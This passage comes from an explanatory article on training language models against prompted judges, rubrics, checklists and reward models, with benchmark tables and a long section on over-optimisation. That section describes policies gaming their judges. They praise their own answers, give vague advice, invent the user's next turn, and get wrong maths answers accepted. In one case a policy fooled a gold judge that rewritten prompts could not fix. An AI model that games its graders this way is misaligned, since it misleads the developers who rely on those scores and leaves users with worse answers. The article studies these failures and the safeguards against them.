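A rubric or a reference answer alone improved the score by about eight points, and the two together by twelve. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric significantly outperformed the rating with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Model-written rubrics based on reference answers score 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another, a difference of 1.3 points, although the set-up appears to be the same. So the results also don't show that a model writes better rubrics than physicians do.

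They also don't show that careful weighting matters. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes matter. The wording of these criteria may also be a problem. One published example, "Does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidosis too quickly, has a weight of −1. Elsewhere, the paper describes such criteria as positively phrased, with a weight of +0.9. If any were worded like the example but weighted +0.9, a "yes" from the judge would have rewarded the mistake.

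HealthBench favours training with rubrics because it scores answers against physicians' criteria, and because GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. Training with rubrics beat training on overall ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The advantage also depended on the judge. In another medical experiment, it was 4.7 percentage points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge but only 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter version.

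Human preferences can also guide how rubrics are written. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does this for long research reports. Its rubric for a report on common network failures has key, important and optional criteria, plus "error" criteria for faults such as listing the failures without explaining them.

### Checklists and reward models on the same prompts

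*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares rubrics with a trained reward model, a comparison that Gunjal and colleagues didn't make. It also includes a judge with a single overall instruction. All the methods used the same source of prompts and the same starting policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

To produce the checklists, four small models first answered each of 130,000 user requests. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then read these answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned them into yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100. These checklists worked better than ones written from the request alone, which risk merely repeating what the user asked for.

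For training, the policy wrote two answers to each request. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on every item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. For items that code could check exactly, such as whether a word appears, they averaged the judge's score with the code's verdict. The answer with the higher weighted total became y⁺ for DPO. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.

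The single-instruction judge used the same model and almost the same prompt, and it also gave 25 scores, but it had no checklist. Another version rated four fixed qualities: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Two reward models, Skywork-27B and ArmoRM-8B, supplied the labels for the other runs. In the table, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers meet detailed requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general chat, and the results here correct for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval.

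| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge with one overall instruction | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with four fixed criteria | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklist for each request | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

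The checklist beat the single instruction on all four benchmarks. The policy trained with the single instruction did worse than the starting policy on three of them. In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the judge without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to nonsense in several languages. With the checklist, the same judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the nonsense 0.

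The paper's title overstates the checklist's advantage over reward models. The checklist did best on the two benchmarks with detailed requirements, and it was the only method that improved the policy on every benchmark. But Skywork's reward model did better on both chat benchmarks, by more than four points on AlpacaEval. ArmoRM and the four fixed criteria also beat the checklist there. A checklist written for a request is good at capturing what the user asked for, but a reward model seems better at capturing what people generally like in an answer.

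The checklist's judge was also far larger than either reward model and could use code. Code doesn't explain the checklist's whole advantage, because checklists also improved the policy on FollowBench without it. The judging took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, whereas training the policy took about three hours. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut the judging to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit.

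Neither reward model was trained on labels that reflected the requirements in these requests. Mu and colleagues made the fairer comparison in that respect, because their annotators were trying to enforce the same behaviour that their rules specified.

In early runs by Viswanathan and colleagues, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They therefore added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, in a suitable tone, and without excessive or off-topic information. A developer could add a preference for brevity in the same way, as a fixed item, and leave the rest of the checklist to cover the particular request.

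### Prompted judges in developers' own training

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge in the model's own training, which removed the need to run a separate, larger judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes combining the model's judgments by voting to provide feedback on open-ended questions. On the original RewardBench, voting over six verdicts raised the model's average score from 87.0 to 89.6.

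*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) extends that idea to rubrics. The policy itself grades answers against written criteria, replacing the separate reward model. This reduces the resources needed for training, but the experiments cover only HealthBench. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses weighted criteria for each question to train a model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Such answers rarely have a single correct version that code can check.

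Developers can also combine rubrics with other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used rubrics to score open-ended questions and code to check problems with known answers. The combination did better than either reward alone. Rubrics can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which a check of the final answer would miss.

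OpenAI has offered customers a similar system for reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains one of its models further on the customer's own task. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduces developers to prompted models as graders. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Graders*, the customer writes the grader's prompt and gets a numerical score for each answer. Other graders compare text or run the customer's code, and a "multigrader" combines several scores with a formula. None of these graders is a reward model trained on the customer's preference labels.

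The formula doesn't have to be a weighted sum. A customer who wants short answers could write

correct × (0.8 + 0.2 × brief)

Like the length penalty that applies only to right answers, this formula gives no credit to a short wrong answer, which fixes the problem with "I don't know" in the wine-stain rubric. OpenAI recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve, because they help the model learn which changes matter. Separate yes-or-no criteria can also produce gradual scores, since the model's answers can meet more of them as training continues.

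OpenAI is now closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Microsoft lists reinforcement fine-tuning with graders on its own platform for OpenAI's o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. The closure limits what customers can train, but OpenAI may still use graders for its own models.

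Trained reward models still have a role in these examples. OpenAI's customers could train without one, and DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers to open-ended questions, but Mu and colleagues got their best balance by adding rules to a reward model. Their approach suits a developer who already has a good general reward model and wants to change a few specific behaviours.

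## What happens when a model is trained hard against a prompted judge?

If training goes on long enough, it usually leads to over-optimisation, where the judge's scores keep rising but the answers stop improving or get worse. This happens because training reinforces all the answers that the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

The cause can be an error by the judge or a gap in the instruction. Suppose the instruction is to prefer the shorter of two equally helpful answers about the wine stain. If the judge overlooks a wrong step in a short answer, a better judge might catch it. But if the policy drops the bleach warning because the instruction doesn't mention warnings, a better judge may reward the omission just as much.

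### How a small error grows

The policy that maximises the training objective in the first section, including its penalty for drifting from the starting model, gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the starting model's answers contain self-praise, and that the judge scores these answers 0.5 points above others of the same quality. Maximising the objective then multiplies the odds of self-praise by e^(0.5/τ).

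| Strength of the penalty, τ | Odds of self-praise multiply by | Share of answers with self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |

The same factor applies to a real improvement worth 0.5 points, so a developer who raises τ to suppress the error also suppresses the improvement.

The policy also has to produce the faulty answers often enough for training to reinforce them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) includes a test with a judge that had a planted flaw. One policy began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 of the faulty answers. A policy with a different starting point wrote only 5 such answers in 76,800 and never learned to exploit the flaw.

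A developer can look for likely faults before training by sampling answers from the policy and checking which bad ones the judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) turns this into a risk score, which is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. If the policy is wrong 70% of the time and the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers, the score is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A preference such as brevity has no answer key, so a person has to decide which of the accepted answers are bad.

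### Faults that one sentence corrected

In early experiments with SALMON, Sun and colleagues noticed three habits in the policy that could raise the instructable reward model's score without improving the answers. The policy gave general advice instead of concrete solutions, praised its own answers, and taught more than the user had asked for, such as adding similar examples after solving a maths problem. The researchers wrote a principle against each habit and included these principles in the reward model's input while training the policy.

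They call these corrections "markedly effective" but don't report how often the policy showed each habit before and after. They did test the reward model on pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data after adding a sentence of self-praise, presumably to the worse answer. The table shows how often each scorer chose the answer people had preferred.

| Scorer | Original pairs | Pairs with added self-praise |
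|---|---|---|
| Reward model after preliminary training only, no principles | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| Reward model with helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Reward model with corrective principles | 69.8% | 89.8% |
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning, prompted as a judge | 68.4% | 20.0% |

A scorer that ignored the self-praise would do equally well on both sets. The corrected reward model's 89.8% therefore means that it penalises self-praise, which is what a developer needs to train the habit out of a policy. The correction lowered its performance on the original pairs by 2.3 percentage points. The prompted judge had nearly the same weakness as the reward model with helpfulness principles. That reward model may have learned the weakness from the judge's labels, because it was less vulnerable before it trained on them.

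Guo and colleagues found a different problem with direct judging. In their first experiments, the policy tended to continue past the end of its answer and write the user's next message, thanking the assistant for its help. They added a sentence to the judge's prompt to specify that an answer that tries to extend the conversation like this is not helpful and honest. They report that this stopped the behaviour but give no figures.

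In both cases the researchers kept the same scorer and changed only its instruction. A reward model that takes no instructions would have had to be retrained on new labels in which people rejected the fault. A program could have caught the invented user message by searching for the label that opens the user's turn, but it couldn't easily have recognised vague advice.

But a person had to notice each fault before anyone could write a sentence about it in the judge's prompt. Sun and colleagues found theirs by inspecting answers, and suggested that language models might later summarise such patterns automatically. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies automatic detection for judges that use rubrics. The researchers plant known biases in a judge, train policies against it, and use an automated system to look for the resulting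 faults in the policies' answers. The typical faults they list still include self-praise, along with flattery and padding.

### How soon the judge's score and quality part

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a separate "gold" judge throughout training, with its scores from 0 to 9 standing in for real quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores, then trained policies against those smaller judges. When the smaller judge scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually got its top score. The gold judge's scores for those policies rose at first and then fell, the usual curve of over-optimisation.

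These judges had learned from labelled scores, as reward models do. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton saw the same curve with judges that had only a prompt. The expert's score rose, then began to fall within a few hundred steps, though when it began to fall varied a lot from run to run.

Quality doesn't always rise at first. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems whose answers could be checked by code. The judge saw each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". Training included no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

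The table gives results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters and solved 33% of the test problems at the start. The last column gives the step at which the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had moved 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%.

| Judge | Test answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 | Test answers that are correct at step 150 | Steps until the judge's error rate had moved 30% of the way |
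|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 9% | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 25% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 30% | 23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 21% | 17 |

Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. This raised the accuracy of the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 percentage points, whereas no judge produced a clear gain. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even with the correct answers, so its flat accuracy under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge is weak evidence against that judge. The drop to 9% is much stronger evidence of harm, because accuracy was still 32% at step 150 with the correct answers as the reward.

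A developer who watched only the training problems would have missed this, because accuracy on those problems rose for 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. In the four combinations that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy's random samples becoming more like its single most likely answer, whose accuracy had barely improved.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were often fluent and mostly correct. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the policy worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

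### Do stronger judges and reasoning judges help?

Within the Qwen2.5 family, Wang's larger judges were harder and slower to exploit. But size is a poor guide across families, since the Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave very different results. The extent of exploitation depended more on how well the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones before training began.

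A judge's own skill seemed to matter more than its lead over the policy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter one had over the larger policy, yet the smaller policy reached the 30% point after 17 steps and the larger policy after 45. With only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations.

Liu and colleagues found that a larger judge without reasoning delayed the fall in quality and usually led to a higher peak, but didn't prevent the fall. Rubrics written by the gold judge improved the smaller judge's agreement with the gold judge, but didn't prevent the fall either.

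The results looked much better when the smaller judges imitated the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. The gold judge's scores then kept rising, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to fool the gold judge. One policy also did very well on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to target the fault, but the judge still failed to detect it. Adding a corrective sentence to the prompt therefore does not always work. It worked for Guo and colleagues because their judge could recognise the fault once the prompt described it.

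A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training didn't show how well it would work in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the policy's score from the gold judge fell during training with the larger judge and rose with the smaller one. Among reasoning judges, those that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse over-optimisation than those that averaged 200, and those that averaged 982 led to the best gold-judge scores. But running the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the policy itself.

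### Prompted judges and reward models under the same pressure

None of these experiments compares a prompted judge with a reward model of the same size that has the same information. The evidence so far favours getting new verdicts on the policy's current answers, but it doesn't show that prompted judges are inherently harder to exploit than reward models.

In Guo and colleagues' summarisation experiment, a policy trained by DPO on stored human labels got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps. A policy trained on PaLM 2-L's judgements of its current answers kept improving throughout a run of about 12,000 steps. Gemini Pro evaluated both policies, so the result doesn't depend on the training judge's scores. But the stored labels covered answers from other models, and the experiment didn't test a reward model. The prompted judge also beat a reward model in Guo and colleagues' comparison described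 earlier, but the reward model was probably much smaller.

Ye and Benton's results are less favourable to prompting. Their prompted judges lasted a few hundred steps, not much longer than the reward model trained only on the expert's scores, which lasted at most 200. A judge fine-tuned on written feedback outlasted both, so detailed feedback protected the policy more than leaving the judge untrained did.

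Ye and Benton also explain why a judge can be useful early in training and harmful later. To a first approximation, a training step changes the expert's average score by an amount proportional to

E[R_exp · A_judge]

where R_exp is the expert's score for an answer and A_judge is how far the judge's score for that answer is above its average for the same prompt. If the judge tends to score an answer above average when the expert does too, the step should improve the policy. This relationship weakened during training. As the obvious faults disappear, the remaining differences between answers may increasingly be ones that the judge assesses badly. The formula is only approximate, and the expert's score sometimes fell even while the two sets of scores were still positively correlated.

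### Judges from the policy's own family

A policy and a judge from the same model family usually share training data and methods. If that data makes a false claim seem plausible, the policy may write the claim and the judge may accept it. Suppose 20% of the policy's answers contain a mistake. An unrelated judge that misses a fifth of those mistakes wrongly accepts 4% of all answers. A related judge that misses three-fifths of them wrongly accepts 12%, so training can reinforce three times as many bad answers.

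The judge and the model being trained are most closely related when they are the same model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes a model that writes answers, judges them and trains on its own judgments, while a hidden answer key is used to measure its accuracy. According to Wang, in a set-up that suppressed reasoning, the model's approval of its answers rose while their accuracy stayed flat. Consistent with this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a judge more often misses faults it couldn't fix on its own.

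Wang's results show that a judge from another family isn't always safer. The policies came from the Qwen2.5 family, and the Qwen2.5 judge held up better than the Llama and OLMo judges of similar size. At the start, it was also the best of the three at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that advantage may have outweighed any errors it shared with the policy.

### Which safeguards work?

The simplest safeguard is to evaluate the policy with a different judge. Guo and colleagues trained with PaLM 2-L and evaluated with Gemini Pro for this reason, though both are Google models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter check, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that applies the same rubric as the training judge. The panel gives credit for a criterion only when all three models agree that the answer meets it. Because only the judges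 differ, a growing gap between the two scores points to errors in the training judge. The gap at the start of training is weaker evidence of such errors, because requiring unanimity can itself lower the panel's score. If each judge independently gave credit for 90% of the criteria an answer met, the panel would give credit for only 73%.

A panel of judges with the same rubric can't be used to find a gap in the instruction, such as a missing criterion for safety warnings. That requires evaluating with a different instruction, as Guo and colleagues did when they measured the general helpfulness of their brevity policies. A second judge can also share the first one's weaknesses. The policy that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge also did well with GPT-4.1, and OpenAI developed both judges.

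Developers can also train with several judges. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026), a different paper from Soumik's, makes the judges' disagreement part of the reward. This should help when the policy exploits an error that only one judge makes.

Human spot checks have worked best in these cases. People reading answers found SALMON's three habits and the problem that Liu and colleagues' gold judge had missed. But small samples can miss rare faults. A person has to read 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that affects 5% of them, and 299 answers if the fault affects 1%.

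Spot checks can also make a developer overconfident in a judge if its prompt was tuned on the same examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that exactly matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, as the paper implies, the judge matched the labels on only about 41% of the other 39. A developer should therefore keep some labelled answers out of the tuning set.

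The drift penalty has worked less well. Sun and colleagues used one and still saw all three habits. Liu and colleagues tested one with judges that didn't reason, and it failed to prevent over-optimisation. This fits the calculation above, in which the penalty limits both useful and harmful changes.

Early stopping works only if the developer has an independent measure of quality and checks it often enough. Ye and Benton scheduled an expert check every 50 steps because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. In Wang's experiments, every judge in the table had passed the 30% point before step 50, so the right interval depends on the set-up. A developer should also save earlier versions of the policy so that it can return to the best one, though early stopping doesn't improve the judge.

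Revising the instruction can improve the judge, but in Ye and Benton's story experiment only the first new rubric helped much. By the later rounds, the judge gave nearly all answers high scores even with a new rubric, so its scores hardly distinguished better answers from worse ones. Before resuming training with a revised instruction, a developer can have the judge rescore some saved answers that show the fault, along with some good ones. If the faulty answers still score as well as the good ones, the new wording won't correct the policy.
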